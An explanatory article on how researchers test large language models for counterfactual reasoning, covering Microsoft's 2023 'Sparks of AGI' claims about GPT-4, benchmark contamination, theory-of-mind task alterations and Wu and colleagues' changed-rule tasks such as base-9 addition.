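# Sparks of artificial general intelligence and the evidence for counterfactual reasoning in large language models

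## What counterfactual reasoning means, and how language models are tested for it

Counterfactual reasoning is reasoning about conditions that differ from the real or usual ones. People do it when they play a familiar game by new rules or ask how yesterday would have gone if they had caught the earlier train. Since 2023 researchers have used it to test large language models, the computer programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude. In March of that year Sébastien Bubeck and colleagues at Microsoft Research argued that GPT-4, then OpenAI's newest model, showed "sparks" of artificial general intelligence (AGI), very roughly, machine ability as broad as a person's. They pointed to its success on many tasks that seemed to need abstract thought. Other researchers began changing the tasks to see whether GPT-4 would still succeed.

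### Reasoning, recall, or both

Developers train a language model on an enormous body of text, adjusting its internal numbers step by step so that it better predicts the next token, which is a word or a piece of one. Training scores the prediction regardless of how the model arrives at it. George Musser, in *AI labs are claiming “AGI” is imminent* (2026), reports the view of Blaise Agüera y Arcas, a vice president at Google, that predicting text is a special kind of training task because doing it well requires learning a great deal about the world as well as grammar. This view is compatible with that of researchers cited in Song, Han and Goodman's survey *Large Language Model Reasoning Failures* (2026), who blame the same training for some of the models' failures because it favors completing a statistical pattern over deliberate reasoning.

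A model may answer a test question correctly because it worked out the answer, or because the question and its answer were in its training text. *Measuring AI Reasoning* (Nwadike, Iklassov and colleagues, 2026) describes a possibility in between, a learned association that still works when the question is reworded but needs no chain of steps. One of its examples is a multiple-choice question about where Sammy might go to be where the people are. A model can pick the right option, "populated areas", from the link between "people" and "populated" alone.

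Riddles illustrate the problem. In one, a cowboy arrives in town on Friday, stays three days and leaves on Friday. The solution is that Friday is his horse. If he leaves on Monday instead, there is nothing to solve. *The Riddle Riddle* (Fascendini, McGregor and colleagues, 2026) tested nine models on 30 pairs, each a real riddle and a near-copy without the trick. The models got 84.9% of the real riddles right and 50.7% of the altered ones, where they often invented a clever answer when a plain one would do. A group of 100 human adults did better on the altered riddles (80.5%) than on the real ones (50.5%).

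To check for memorization directly, the same researchers showed each model the first 40% of every real riddle and asked it to continue word for word. The models reproduced up to 43% of the riddles almost exactly. The more fully a model had memorized a riddle, the more likely it was to solve it and the less likely it was to answer the altered twin correctly. This is better evidence of reliance on memory than the drop in accuracy, because if some riddles were just easier than others, one would expect accuracy on a riddle and its twin to rise together. Still, the models got about half of the altered riddles right, and all nine ran without the extended reasoning that current models can do before they answer.

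*Large Reasoning Models Are (Not Yet) Multilingual Latent Reasoners* (2026) gives the logic behind such tests. A model that reasons should change its answer when an edit changes what the question means, and should be unaffected when an edit changes only the wording. A model that relies on memory will tend to give the old answer in the first case and may fail in the second. However, *MemoReason* (2026) pairs questions about real facts with fictitious questions of identical structure, and concludes that direct recall of facts is not the main way memory distorts the reasoning of recent models.

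### Contamination

A benchmark is a fixed set of questions for comparing models. It is contaminated when those questions, or close copies of them, appear in a model's training data. *Are Large Language Models Truly Smarter Than Humans?* (2026) lists the usual routes: web crawlers collect the benchmark's own files, blog posts and teaching materials repeat the problems, later rounds of training use similar questions, and some developers deliberately include test items to raise their leaderboard rank. Developers who filter out exact copies can still miss paraphrases and translations.

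The extent to which models have memorized benchmarks varies widely. *Benchleaking Is Accelerating* (2026) tested four public base models, which have been trained only to predict text, by giving them benchmark questions and letting them keep writing after they had answered. Baidu's ERNIE-5.5-Flash-Base went on to write other questions and answers from the same tests, though these were not in its input. It reproduced 96% of HumanEval, a set of short programming problems, including a typo in the original. When every leaked item was counted as wrong, its average over 20 benchmarks fell from 85.17 to 68.55, and it dropped from first of the four models to last. DeepSeek-V4-Flash-Base's average fell only from 77.95 to 76.48. The adjusted scores are lower bounds, because a model may well be able to solve some of the problems it has memorized.

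*From Small to Large* (2026) compares twelve models' accuracy on medical exam questions that they could and could not reconstruct from memory. With answer choices, the models scored 7.4 percentage points higher on the questions they could reconstruct, and without choices the gap was 14.5 points. Some of that difference may not be due to memory, because the most widely circulated questions could also be easier. But the larger gap without choices makes sense if choices help a model answer questions it doesn't remember.

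Writing new questions keeps a model from repeating answers it has already seen, but a correct answer to a new question doesn't prove that the model reasoned. Nwadike and colleagues imagine one model that has seen three school math problems of a certain type and another that has seen 10,000. The next problem may be new to both. The first model may have to reason its way to the answer, while the second may be able to rely on something closer to muscle memory. To find out whether a model is reasoning, a tester has to change more than the numbers in the question.

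### Two meanings of "counterfactual"

*Reasoning or Reciting?* (Wu, Qiu and colleagues, 2023) proposed testing language models by changing a task's rules. It treats a task as a function *f*<sub>*w*</sub> that turns an input *x* into an output *y* under a set of conditions *w*. In arithmetic, *w* includes the convention that numbers are in base 10. The default conditions are the ones that most examples in the training text follow. A **counterfactual task** is the same task with one of its default conditions replaced, such as addition in base 9.

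An everyday example of counterfactual reasoning is playing a card game in which the lowest card wins instead of the highest. A player who understands how the game works adjusts at once, but one who has only learned that kings win will play the king and lose.

The result of such a test is usually the *default-counterfactual gap*, which is accuracy under the usual rule minus accuracy under the changed one. A large gap suggests that the model's method is tied to the usual rule, but only if the changed version is about equally hard and the model has understood the new rule. To test the second condition, Wu and colleagues add a comprehension check, an easier question whose answer shows whether the model is following the changed rule. They require only that the changed rule be less common than the usual one, so it can be a known idea, such as base-9 arithmetic, and can appear in the training text.

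The word has a different meaning in the study of causation, where a **causal counterfactual** is a question about what would have happened in a particular case if one thing had been different. Suppose a caterer charges $12 a tray plus a delivery fee that the customer has forgotten, and five trays came to $75. What would eight trays have cost? The five trays alone cost $60, so the fee was $15, and eight trays would have cost $96 plus $15, or $111. Answering the question requires using what did happen to infer a hidden circumstance, in this case the fee. In the computer scientist Judea Pearl's account, this is the first of three steps, followed by changing one factor and working out the result.

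If the question gives the delivery fee, no backward step is needed and the rest is ordinary calculation. Vashishtha, Dai and colleagues (2025) make this objection to much earlier work, including that of Wu and colleagues, in *Executable Counterfactuals*. They argue that a changed-rule question contains everything needed to answer it, so a model can succeed without inferring a hidden fact. They acknowledge that many of the researchers they criticize never set out to study causation. When they gave models the same problems with the hidden value revealed and then concealed, concealing it cut the accuracy of strong models such as o4-mini and Claude-4-Sonnet by 25 to 40%.

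Success at causal counterfactuals does not show that a model can reason under changed rules, either. A model could recover the caterer's fee using ordinary base-10 arithmetic, which is common in its training text, and then fail when the base changes. A claim that a model "can" or "cannot" reason counterfactually is therefore hard to interpret without knowing which kind of question the researchers asked.

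### Written working and chance

It also matters whether the model wrote out its working before answering. A language model does a limited amount of computation per token, so it may not be able to solve a problem in a single pass if the solution takes many steps that each depend on the one before. Nwadike and colleagues explain that written working helps because each step becomes part of the model's input, so the model can store a partial result and build on it. They cite a theoretical result by Merrill and Sabharwal about an idealized version of the transformer, the design behind most language models. If this transformer is allowed to write *t*(*n*) tokens of working on an input of length *n*, it can simulate any computation that takes a Turing machine *t*(*n*) steps.

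Step-by-step prompting, or chain-of-thought prompting, takes advantage of this. The user asks the model to write out its intermediate steps before it answers. A reasoning model does so without being asked, because its developers have trained it to write long working first. They usually use reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts many problems, a program checks the answers, and training makes the kinds of working that led to correct answers more likely. If a model scores poorly when it has to answer at once, that is only weak evidence that a reasoning model would do poorly, or even that the same model would if it could write out its steps.

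A score also needs to be compared with chance, the accuracy that blind guessing would earn. Chance is 25% on questions with four options, 50% on evenly balanced yes-or-no questions, and close to zero when the answer could be any number. A score of 50% can therefore show real ability on a four-option test but is no better than guessing on a balanced yes-or-no test. *Disentangling generalization and memorization in large language models using chess* (2026) reports that models without added reasoning fell to the level of random play when the training data contained little that resembled the task. In Wu and colleagues' tests, models beat chance on most of the changed tasks but did much worse than under the usual rules, which is evidence against both the claim that they only recite and the claim that they only reason.

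### Sound reasoning and right answers

Reasoning is sound here when the answer follows from the stated premises by steps that also work in other cases. Logicians normally require true premises as well, but that requirement doesn't fit counterfactual tasks, which deliberately use false or unusual premises.

A correct answer does not show that the reasoning behind it was sound. *Curing Miracle Steps in LLM Mathematical Reasoning with Rubric Rewards* (2025) examines solutions that reach the correct answer even though their reasoning breaks down. When models were asked for only a final answer, the correct one was among their top candidates surprisingly often, especially on problems where their written reasoning had broken down in this way. The paper attributes much of this to memorized answers, and some to luck where only a few answers are possible. In *GRACE* (2026), a benchmark for reasoning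 about a supplied text, 49.5% of the solutions with at least one step unfaithful to that text still ended in the right answer. Some of those models had relied on remembered facts that happened to fit. Others had made a mistake and then corrected it, which hardly counts against them.

A model can also give a wrong answer despite understanding the counterfactual. It might work out the caterer's $15 fee correctly and set up the right sum, but then multiply eight by twelve and get 86. Vashishtha and colleagues raise this problem with earlier causal tests, in which a wrong answer could come from misreading the causal structure or from a numerical error.

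Nwadike and colleagues recommend checking a model's written reasoning as well as its answer. They ask whether each step is correct and consistent with the rest, and whether the model relied on the steps it wrote. To test this reliance, researchers can change a step that should affect the answer and see whether the answer changes. Nwadike and colleagues acknowledge that sometimes it doesn't, so written reasoning is useful evidence of how a model reached its answer but not an exact record of the process.

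### What "artificial general intelligence" means

AGI has no agreed definition, and many of the proposed definitions come from the companies trying to build it (*Pathways to AGI*, 2026). OpenAI's 2018 charter defines it as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work". Researchers at Google DeepMind instead proposed a scale that rates how well a system performs separately from how wide a range of tasks it covers. According to *Characterizing AI Agents for Alignment and Governance* (2025), a general system is "Competent" on this scale once it matches the 50th percentile of skilled adults across most tasks, and systems from around 2024 had reached only "Emerging", the level below.

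The choice of definition makes a great difference. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026) cites a survey of AI researchers whose median dates were 2047 for machines that outperform humans at every task and 2116 for the full automation of labor. When the head of the chipmaker NVIDIA and the president of OpenAI both suggested in September 2026 that AGI had arrived, neither gave a definition or a test, according to the AGI Society's *Evaluating Recent Claims of AGI* (2026).

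OpenAI's definition concerns results, so a system could in principle meet it largely by recall if the work were familiar enough. *A Definition of AGI* (Hendrycks, Song and colleagues, 2025) leaves less room for that. It requires an AI to match or exceed "the cognitive versatility and proficiency of a well-educated adult" and scores it on ten abilities worth ten points each. One is on-the-spot reasoning, the ability to solve new problems that learned habits alone cannot handle. GPT-4 scored 27 out of 100 overall and zero out of ten for on-the-spot reasoning, while GPT-5, released in 2025, scored 57 overall and seven for on-the-spot reasoning.

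## March 2023: Microsoft's claim that GPT-4 showed sparks of general intelligence

Bubeck's group at Microsoft Research had been experimenting with GPT-4 for months when OpenAI announced it. Microsoft, which had invested $13 billion in OpenAI, had early access. The group published its findings in *Sparks of Artificial General Intelligence*, a paper of about 155 pages. This account of the paper is based on published reviews and an interview with Bubeck in Microsoft Research's *AI Frontiers* (2023).

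Bubeck and colleagues wrote that GPT-4 could reasonably be viewed as "an early (yet still incomplete) version" of an AGI system. They based this mainly on the breadth of its abilities. GPT-4 could solve new and difficult problems in mathematics, programming, medicine, law and psychology without special prompting, and they judged its performance "strikingly close to human-level". The Decoder, a technology news site, quotes the accompanying caveats that the claim did not mean GPT-4 was perfect, could do everything a person can, or had motives and goals of its own. The Decoder took the message to be that GPT-4 had more general intelligence than older models, which is a much weaker claim than the paper's title suggests.

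Microsoft tested an early, text-only version of GPT-4. Khaleej Times' *Microsoft says new AI shows signs of human reasoning*, a reprint of a New York Times article, reports that OpenAI had not yet fine-tuned this version to avoid hate speech and misinformation, and that Microsoft considered it more powerful than the public version. Outside researchers therefore could not repeat the experiments on the same model.

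The group took its definition of intelligence from a 1994 public statement that researchers led by the psychologist Linda Gottfredson published in *The Wall Street Journal*. The statement also defended claims about race and intelligence that mainstream science now rejects. It describes intelligence as a very general mental capability that includes reasoning, planning, solving problems, thinking abstractly, understanding complex ideas, learning quickly and learning from experience. The group roughly followed this list in its tests, using programming and mathematics to probe abstract thought, and games and software tools to probe planning and, to some extent, learning.

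### Why Bubeck set benchmarks aside

Bubeck thought the usual benchmarks could no longer measure a model like GPT-4. He did not know what was in its training data, so he had to assume it might include any public test. Google's BIG-bench, a large collection of tasks, contained a code that a model should know only if it had seen the files, and GPT-4 knew it. Shapira, Levy and colleagues (2023), in *Clever Hans or Neural Theory of Mind?*, point out that OpenAI acknowledged training GPT-4 on BIG-bench test data. Bubeck also found the benchmarks too easy. If a model gets nearly everything right, the score shows little about the limits of its abilities.

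Exams for people also take much about the candidate for granted. GPT-4 passed mock interviews for software engineering jobs at Amazon, Google and Meta, and outscored every human user of the practice website on the Amazon questions. Bubeck warned against concluding that Amazon could hire it. Interviewers have no reason to check whether a candidate will remember today's work tomorrow, but GPT-4 would not have, because it started every session with no memory of earlier ones. Psychologists can infer a lot from a few test scores because people who do well on one kind of mental test tend to do well on others. That may not hold for language models, and *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI* (2026) observes that AI researchers have argued about general intelligence largely without referring to research on human testing.

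The Microsoft researchers asked GPT-4 creative, often open-ended questions that they did not expect to find online, and followed up on its answers. Bubeck considers this kind of exchange essential to intelligence. A search engine can also answer hard questions, but it can't explain or discuss its answers.

Open-ended questions are hard to grade because they have no answer key. In one of the paper's example proofs, GPT-4 relied on a function *g* satisfying *g*(*x*) + *g*(*y*) ≤ 2*xy* for a certain pair of numbers. It ruled out having both *g*(*x*) > *x*² and *g*(*y*) ≥ *y*², but did not properly explain why. One reader called the step nonsense. Two others supplied the missing explanation. If both held, the sum would be greater than *x*² + *y*², which is at least 2*xy* because (*x* − *y*)² is never negative. The first reader then withdrew the claim that the proof was incorrect and called it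 incomplete. A grader has to decide whether GPT-4 left out an easy step or never worked it out, and cannot tell from the written proof.

### The unicorn and other successes

Bubeck first tested GPT-4 with mathematical puzzles and poetry, but each time he wondered whether it was matching patterns from something on the internet. He changed his mind after asking it to draw a unicorn in TikZ, a language mathematicians use mainly for diagrams. He chose a unicorn because his three-year-old daughter loved them. TikZ code consists of instructions for lines and shapes, and another program has to run it to produce the picture. GPT-4's code produced an imperfect but recognizable unicorn.

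He was fairly sure that nobody had posted TikZ code for a unicorn, and said that further experiments confirmed this, so he ruled out copying. He was more impressed by how abstract the drawing was. It had a head, legs, a tail and a horn, and he took this to mean that GPT-4 had grasped the concept of a unicorn. He contrasted it with earlier image-recognition networks, which could label a picture of a cat correctly but mislabel it after a tiny change. Researchers had taken that fragility as a sign that the networks did not really have the concept of a cat.

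The group then deleted the code for the horn and asked GPT-4 to change the program to draw a unicorn again. GPT-4 restored the horn. This is better evidence than the original drawing, because GPT-4 had to find the right place for a horn in a picture it could not see. It could still have relied on code for other animals, or on unicorns in other drawing languages. A unicorn in the usual pose is also the easiest case, and later researchers asked for rotated drawings.

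In another test, the group asked GPT-4 for a rhyming proof that there are infinitely many prime numbers. Euclid's proof is short: multiply all the primes on any finite list, add one, and the result must have a prime factor that is not on the list. The writer Zvi Mowshowitz, who reviewed the paper soon after it appeared, was unimpressed because he thought the proof must have been in the training data many times, so GPT-4 only had to turn it into verse, which it does easily. He suggested that a poem that doesn't rhyme would have been harder.

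The egg puzzle is harder to explain that way. The researchers asked GPT-4 how to stack a book, nine eggs, a laptop, a bottle and a nail stably. It suggested arranging the eggs in three rows on the book and laying the laptop on top, which would give a flat surface for the next layer. The answer startled the researchers because the puzzle seems to require a feel for weight and balance. But it is only one answer, and nobody outside Microsoft could test the same model on many similar puzzles.

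GPT-4 could also use software tools. If the prompt mentioned commands for searching the web or doing a calculation, GPT-4 would write them when needed. Bubeck said it could even use a tool he had just invented, given a description in plain English. Mowshowitz found the setup too leading, since a model that has just read about a search command is quite likely to write one. He wanted a test that did not point so directly to the tool.

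Bubeck offered a hypothesis about why predicting text would produce such abilities. He suggested that GPT-4's training data was so varied that the model could make sense of it only by becoming intelligent. He supported this with a small experiment from the year before, in which his group compared a network trained only on systems of linear equations with one trained on the same equations plus Wikipedia. The first could solve systems with three variables, like those in its training data, but failed with four or five. The second could solve those as well. This showed transfer beyond the training examples, but in a much simpler system than GPT-4. Bubeck called his idea a reasonable hypothesis that might take years or decades to test.

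### What GPT-4 got wrong

Bubeck and colleagues also described many failures. GPT-4 made up facts. When they asked where the McDonald's was at Seattle's airport, for example, it gave the wrong gate. It could solve Olympiad-level mathematics problems and then make a mistake adding two numbers. They called its patterns of intelligence "decidedly not human-like". Bubeck thought GPT-4 fell short of full AGI mainly because it lacked memory and could not learn new concepts from one session to the next. He also said it could not yet prove new theorems, which he thought would be the cleanest test. The 1994 list includes both learning from experience and planning, so GPT-4 did not meet the group's own definition in at least two respects.

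Some of the evidence on planning came from arithmetic. One problem was 116 × 114 + 178 × 157, which requires finding two products, 13,224 and 27,946, and adding them to get 41,170. GPT-4 did poorly on such problems when it answered immediately. With step-by-step prompting, its accuracy rose to 100% for numbers from 1 to 40 and to 90% for numbers from 1 to 200. "Sparks of Artificial General Intelligence" attributed the original failures to a lack of planning. Mowshowitz thought it was more accurate to say that GPT-4 could not carry out steps it did not write down. His reading fits the improvement better, because the prompt told GPT-4 to work through the problem in writing but did not supply a plan specific to it.

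Bubeck's favorite demonstration was a puzzle that starts with 3 × 7 + 21 × 27 = 588 and asks which single digit on the left to change to reach a given total. If the target is 595, the only solution is to change the 3 to a 4, which gives 28 + 567. A person would try several changes before answering, but GPT-4 picked a digit more or less at random and then defended its choice. Bubeck said that once GPT-4 had written down a mistake, the mistake became "part of its truth".

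The failure closest to a counterfactual task involved an application programming interface (API), a set of functions that a program can call. The group gave GPT-4 an easy task and an API in which familiar functions worked in reverse. For example, if a function normally returns the letter at a given position in a word, the reversed version counts from the end, so asking for the first letter of "table" returns *e*. GPT-4 called the reversed function as though it counted from the start. It made the same mistake with a reversed function for joining pieces of text. In one example it reported the reversal as an error.

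This result seems to conflict with Bubeck's remark that GPT-4 could use a tool he had just made up, but familiarity may explain the difference. A reversed function closely resembles one that GPT-4 had seen many times, so it could fall back on the usual behavior, which it could not do with an entirely new function. Mowshowitz instead thought GPT-4 had trouble with negation and reversal in general. He suspected that this was also why it failed to write a poem whose last line reversed the words of the first, which the paper had presented as a failure of planning. Testing GPT-4 on a changed rule that involves no reversal, such as arithmetic in base 9 instead of base 10, would help to separate the two explanations.

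### The objections

The scientist and author Gary Marcus called the paper a press release "masquerading as science". He thought the claim was too vague to be wrong, since one could also call a calculator an early and incomplete version of AGI. His more serious complaint was that OpenAI had revealed neither GPT-4's design nor its training data, so nobody outside the company could tell whether it was reasoning about new problems or had seen similar ones. The computer scientist Ernest Davis told him that OpenAI had also begun adding users' experiments to the training data. If so, a question might no longer be new to the model after someone had asked it.

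Several academics also suspected that the paper was publicity. Maarten Sap of Carnegie Mellon University said that big companies were using the research paper format for "PR pitches", and noted that Bubeck and colleagues admitted in their introduction to a subjective and informal approach. Talia Ringer of the University of Illinois thought that the paper showed some interesting phenomena and then made "some really over-the-top claims" (Siebel School, *Some Glimpse AGI in ChatGPT. Others Call It a Mirage*, 2023).

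Others doubted that GPT-4's output was enough to show how the model had produced it. Alison Gopnik, a psychologist at Berkeley, said it was not clear that the text came from anything like human reasoning or common sense. In Wired's *What's AGI, and Why Are AI Experts Skeptical?* (2023), the language researcher Allyson Ettinger explains that a model can become very good at producing fluent language simply by being trained on a great deal of it. In her view, researchers still had to determine how much reasoning also takes place. According to MIT News, Josh Tenenbaum of MIT called GPT-4 remarkable but quite different from human intelligence, partly because it lacks the motivation he considers crucial to the human mind.

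The paper's caveats answer some of these objections. Bubeck and colleagues had already said that GPT-4 had no motives of its own and that it could not plan well, which was another of Marcus's complaints. But admitting that a test is informal does not make its results more reliable, and outsiders still could not know what GPT-4 had read. That secrecy made Bubeck give up on benchmarks, but it is a problem for his own questions too. He could search the internet for a TikZ unicorn, but he said he did not know exactly what OpenAI had used for training. Mowshowitz's opinion of GPT-4 changed little, which seems a fair response to a long list of striking examples chosen by the people making the claim.

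### Belief tasks and small alterations

Bubeck and colleagues wrote that GPT-4 had "a very advanced level of theory of mind", a claim that others could easily test. Theory of mind is the ability to reason about what other people think, want and believe. In the interview, Bubeck said that he could not really distinguish GPT-4 from an adult in this respect, and that it had given him good advice after an argument with his wife. By Shapira and colleagues' count, the paper supported this claim with about ten examples.

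Psychologists usually test theory of mind in children with stories about false beliefs. In one type, a container is mislabeled, and the child has to predict what a newcomer will think is inside. In the other, Sally puts a marble in her basket and leaves, and Anne moves it to a box. A child who understands false beliefs will say that Sally will look in the basket. Early in 2023, the researcher Michal Kosinski reported that GPT-3.5, GPT-4's predecessor, passed such tests about as well as a nine-year-old.

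*Large Language Models Fail on Trivial Alterations to Theory-of-Mind Tasks* (Ullman, 2023) changed small details in Kosinski's stories that should change the answer. In the original, Sam finds an opaque bag of popcorn labeled "chocolate", and GPT-3.5 correctly gave "chocolate" a 99% probability as what Sam believes is inside. When Ullman made the bag transparent, GPT-3.5 still gave "chocolate" 95%. It gave 98% when Sam could not read, and 87% when Sam had filled the bag and written the label herself.

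The results also depended on how Ullman asked. In the story with the transparent bag, GPT-3.5 favored "popcorn" when the sentence to complete was about what Sam loves eating. An earlier version of the paper had reported the opposite, apparently because of an extra space in the prompt. Any single answer is therefore weak evidence for or against the model. Ullman still thinks failures should count for more than the average score. If a machine gets 100 simple multiplications right but completely fails at 213 × 261, one should suspect that it memorized the answers and never learned to multiply.

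Shapira, Sap and colleagues wrote more stories of this kind and tested GPT-4 on them. GPT-4 was right 97.5% of the time on Kosinski's standard stories about moved objects. Its accuracy was 0% when the character could see the object on returning, because the containers were transparent or the object was *on* them instead of *in* them. Guessing would have scored about 50%, so GPT-4 was consistently giving the answer to the original story. By the standard that Bubeck applied to older image networks, it did not have the concept of a false belief.

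An older model, davinci-002, did better on these alterations, scoring 66.7% for transparent containers and 71.4% for "on". But it did worse on the standard stories, and it may just have been more likely to name the object's real location, which is the correct answer in the altered ones. Shapira and colleagues also suggest that models trained to be helpful may treat every detail in a story as relevant, including a misleading label. They acknowledge that GPT-4 might have done better if it had been able to write out its reasoning before choosing an answer.

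In *Dissecting the Ullman Variations with a SCALPEL*, Pi, Vadaparty and Bergen (2024) looked for the exact point where GPT-4 went wrong. They used stories in which Anna finds a transparent container of ice cream labeled "jam", and added one piece of information to the stories at a time.

| What the story adds | GPT-4's accuracy |
|---|---|
| Nothing beyond the transparent container | 20% |
| Anyone can see inside the container | 20% |
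| Anna reads the label, then looks at the container | 40% |
| She also recognizes what the label says | 27% |
| She also visualizes what is inside | 56% |
| She also recognizes what is inside | 90% |

Pi and colleagues conclude that GPT-4 was failing to infer that someone who looks at a transparent container will recognize what is in it. When told this, it could usually work out the rest. Although the last addition arguably comes close to stating the answer, the control sentence about recognizing the label is almost identical and helped very little, so GPT-4 was responding to what the new information meant and not just to a longer story. The failure on transparent containers therefore does not show that GPT-4 could not reason about beliefs at all.

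Success on the standard versions is also hard to interpret. *Understanding Large Language Models* (2026) describes a 2024 collection of published theory-of-mind tests on which GPT-4 matched people on false beliefs and surpassed them on irony, but warns that many of the tests were probably in GPT-4's training data. Ullman's alterations are now public too, so de Haan, van der Putten and van Duijn (2026) wrote new stories based on the same principles for *Reasoning Promotes Robustness in Theory of Mind Tasks* and gave them to four reasoning models: GPT-5, Claude, DeepSeek's R1 and Grok 3 mini.

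The models solved most of them, including one about toys in a see-through shoe box. Claude did better with extended reasoning switched on. Every model scored zero on two of the stories, except GPT-5, which got half marks on the first. In that story, a flower moves from a transparent bag to an aquarium while its owner is out, and in the second it moves from the top of a chest to the top of a suitcase. De Haan and colleagues suggest that the answer is obvious only to someone who can picture the room. Claude's reasoning suggests that habit also played a part, because Claude called the suitcase story a "classic false belief task" and gave the classic answer.

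These two failures are weaker evidence than they look. Ullman's version of the second story states that the character looks around the room, but the new version leaves this out, so the flower's owner, who has only just come in, might well go to the chest first. De Haan and colleagues did not give the stories to people, so it is unclear how many would give the intended answer. Unlike Ullman, they attribute such failures to odd wording and think the models already had most of the necessary skills. That fits Pi and colleagues' results, though a skill that depends so much on wording is less than what Bubeck described.

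More recent experiments require models to do more than complete a story. In one from the *Proceedings of the 2nd Workshop on Advancing Artificial Intelligence* (2026), models estimated where someone with a false belief would look for an object. Adults who know the object's true location tend to overestimate the chance that the other person will look there. GPT-5 did not show this bias and assigned nearly 100% probability to the correct container, while GPT-4o was inconsistent. *Theory of Mind and Persuasion Beyond Conversation* (2026) required models to plan and act so that someone would end up with a particular belief. GPT-5 did better than people, and about as well as when it only had to answer questions. Claude Sonnet 4.5's odds of success on false-belief tasks were about one-eighth as high when it had to act as when it only had to answer questions.

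Games can test the same ability without a story that the model might recognize. Sohail, Zhong and colleagues (2026), in *Assessing mentalization in humans and large language models*, had models and people play repeatedly against computer opponents. In one game, an employee chooses whether to work or shirk while an employer, played by a program that adapts to the employee's past choices, chooses whether to inspect. GPT-5 did about as well as people. GPT-4.1 averaged 18.5 points per round when it only chose a move, but 27.8, close to the human level, when it had to predict the employer's choice first. The other game was rock-paper-scissors with the moves renamed J, Q and Z, against opponents that reasoned to different depths. GPT-5 adjusted how far ahead it reasoned for each opponent and outscored the human players.

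## July 2023: eleven familiar tasks with one rule changed

Bubeck tried to rule out recall by asking GPT-4 questions that he did not expect to find online. In July 2023 Wu and colleagues, most of them at MIT, tested for recall more systematically. They changed one rule in each of eleven tasks and compared the models' accuracy on the original and changed versions. They tested GPT-4, GPT-3.5, an early version of Anthropic's Claude, and Google's PaLM-2, whose largest version was not available to the public. Their GPT-4 was a public version from March 2023, later than the one Microsoft had used. All of these models predate the first reasoning models, so their scores are a poor guide to what models can do in late 2026.

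### New rules instead of new questions

In *Can Large Language Models Reason?*, the computer scientist Melanie Mitchell gives an example of memorization. An undergraduate researcher, Horace He, gave GPT-4 ten programming problems published before 2021, when its training text ended, and ten published afterwards. GPT-4 solved all the older problems and none of the newer ones. New questions can expose this kind of memorization, but a model that had learned to add only in base 10 would still get new base-10 sums right.

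In the notation *f*<sub>*w*</sub>(*x*), where *x* is the question and *w* is the set of conditions, ordinary tests vary *x* and leave *w* alone. Wu and colleagues varied *w*. Their prompts had one part that described the task and the question, and another that described the conditions. They write the model's answer as

*h*(*f*, *w*, *x*) = argmax<sub>*y*′</sub> *P*(*y*′ | prompt<sub>*f*</sub>(*f*, *x*), prompt<sub>*w*</sub>(*w*)),

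which means the output *y*′ that the model considers most probable given both parts of the prompt. Comparing every possible output would be impractical, so they used the usual approximation of having the model generate its answer token by token.

In their slides, Wu and colleagues illustrate the possibilities with addition. A model could have one procedure that works for any base: add the last digits, carry if the total is too big for one digit, and move left. Its accuracy should then be about the same in every base. Or it could have a good procedure for base 10 and a separate, much worse one for base 9, and so do badly in base 9. If it used a mixture of general and specialized methods, its accuracy would drop but not collapse.

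The comprehension check describes the conditions in the same way but uses a much simpler task, *g*<sub>*w*</sub>. This task must have different answers under the two rules, so that a model can't pass by applying the usual rule. Wu and colleagues had to rely on intuition to decide which tasks were simpler.

### Adding 27 and 62 in base 9

In base 10, 27 + 62 is 89. Base 9 has only the digits 0 to 8, and each column is worth nine times the column to its right. The sum then goes like this:

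1. In the right-hand column, 7 + 2 is nine. Nine in base 9 is 10, so write 0 and carry 1.
2. In the next column, 2 + 6 plus the carried 1 is nine again, so write 0 and carry 1.
3. The carried 1 goes in a new column, and the answer is 100.

Converting to base 10 confirms this. In base 9, 27 means 2 × 9 + 7 = 25, and 62 means 6 × 9 + 2 = 56. They add up to 81, which is 9 × 9, or 100 in base 9.

In the comprehension check, the model has to name the next number. The number after 78 is 79 in base 10 but 80 in base 9. Wu and colleagues used 200 such questions for each base. Half of the starting numbers ended in the base's highest digit, which required a carry, and half ended in 0, which did not.

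In the main test, each model got 1,000 two-digit sums per base. The test left out sums that have the same answer in base 10, such as 12 + 13, which is 25 in both base 9 and base 10. A model that ignored the instruction and added in base 10 would therefore score zero.

With step-by-step prompting, GPT-4 got 98.2% of the sums right in base 10 and 38.6% in base 9. It passed 90% of the base-9 comprehension checks, so misunderstanding the base cannot account for most of its errors. It did better in the other bases, scoring 60.2% in base 8, 56.5% in base 11 and 74% in base 16. In base 9, GPT-3.5 scored 9.8%, and Claude and PaLM-2 scored below 1%, but these three models also failed many more of the checks. Claude passed fewer than half in base 9, so it may not have understood the task.

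Mowshowitz had attributed GPT-4's mistakes with Microsoft's reversed functions to a general difficulty with reversal. Adding in base 9 doesn't reverse anything, so difficulty with reversal cannot be the only reason GPT-4 had trouble with changed rules.

A model can reach the correct answer without carrying digits in the unfamiliar base. *Why Do Reasoning Models Lose Coverage?* (2026), which reuses the addition prompt, includes a solution that converts 66 and 50 from base 7 to 48 and 35 in base 10, adds them to get 83, and converts the total back to 146. The reasoning is sound, but it avoids base-7 addition by adding in base 10.

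### GPT-4's scores on all eleven tasks

The table gives GPT-4's accuracy in percent when the prompt included the sentence "Let's think step by step." Wu and colleagues tested program writing (marked with an asterisk) only without that sentence. For addition and directions, the table uses the changed rule on which GPT-4 did worst.

| Task | Changed rule | Usual rule | Changed rule score | Comprehension check |
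|---|---|---|---|---|
| Addition | Base 9 | 98.2 | 38.6 | 90.0 |
| Running programs | Lists count from 1 | 73.5 | 24.8 | 90.9 |
| Writing programs* | Lists count from 1 | 82.5 | 40.5 | 78.1 |
| Finding subject and verb | Average of five other word orders | 76.0 | 68.6 | 97.0 |
| Logic | False premises | 98.8 | 82.7 | 97.4 |
| Directions | Rotated by 180 degrees | 98.0 | 9.0 | 100.0 |
| Drawing | Upside down | 86.0 | 51.0 | 99.0 |
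| Guitar chords | Average of five other tunings | 42.5 | 17.3 | 100.0 |
| Notes in melodies | Other keys | 64.3 | 44.9 | 94.3 |
| Chess openings | Knights and bishops swapped | 87.8 | 53.6 | 100.0 |
| SET card game | Different rule for numbers | 100.0 | 61.0 | 96.0 |

GPT-4 did worse on every task under the changed rule, and it usually passed the comprehension check. The drops ranged from 7 to 89 points, and some are better evidence than others.

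### Programs, logic and grammar

The programming language Python counts the items in a list from 0, so item 1 in the list "a", "b", "c" is "b". Wu and colleagues invented ThonPy, which is the same except that it counts from 1, so item 1 is "a". The prompt explained the difference and gave about a dozen examples. Some other features of the language change with the numbering and others stay the same, so a model can't just subtract one from every number in brackets.

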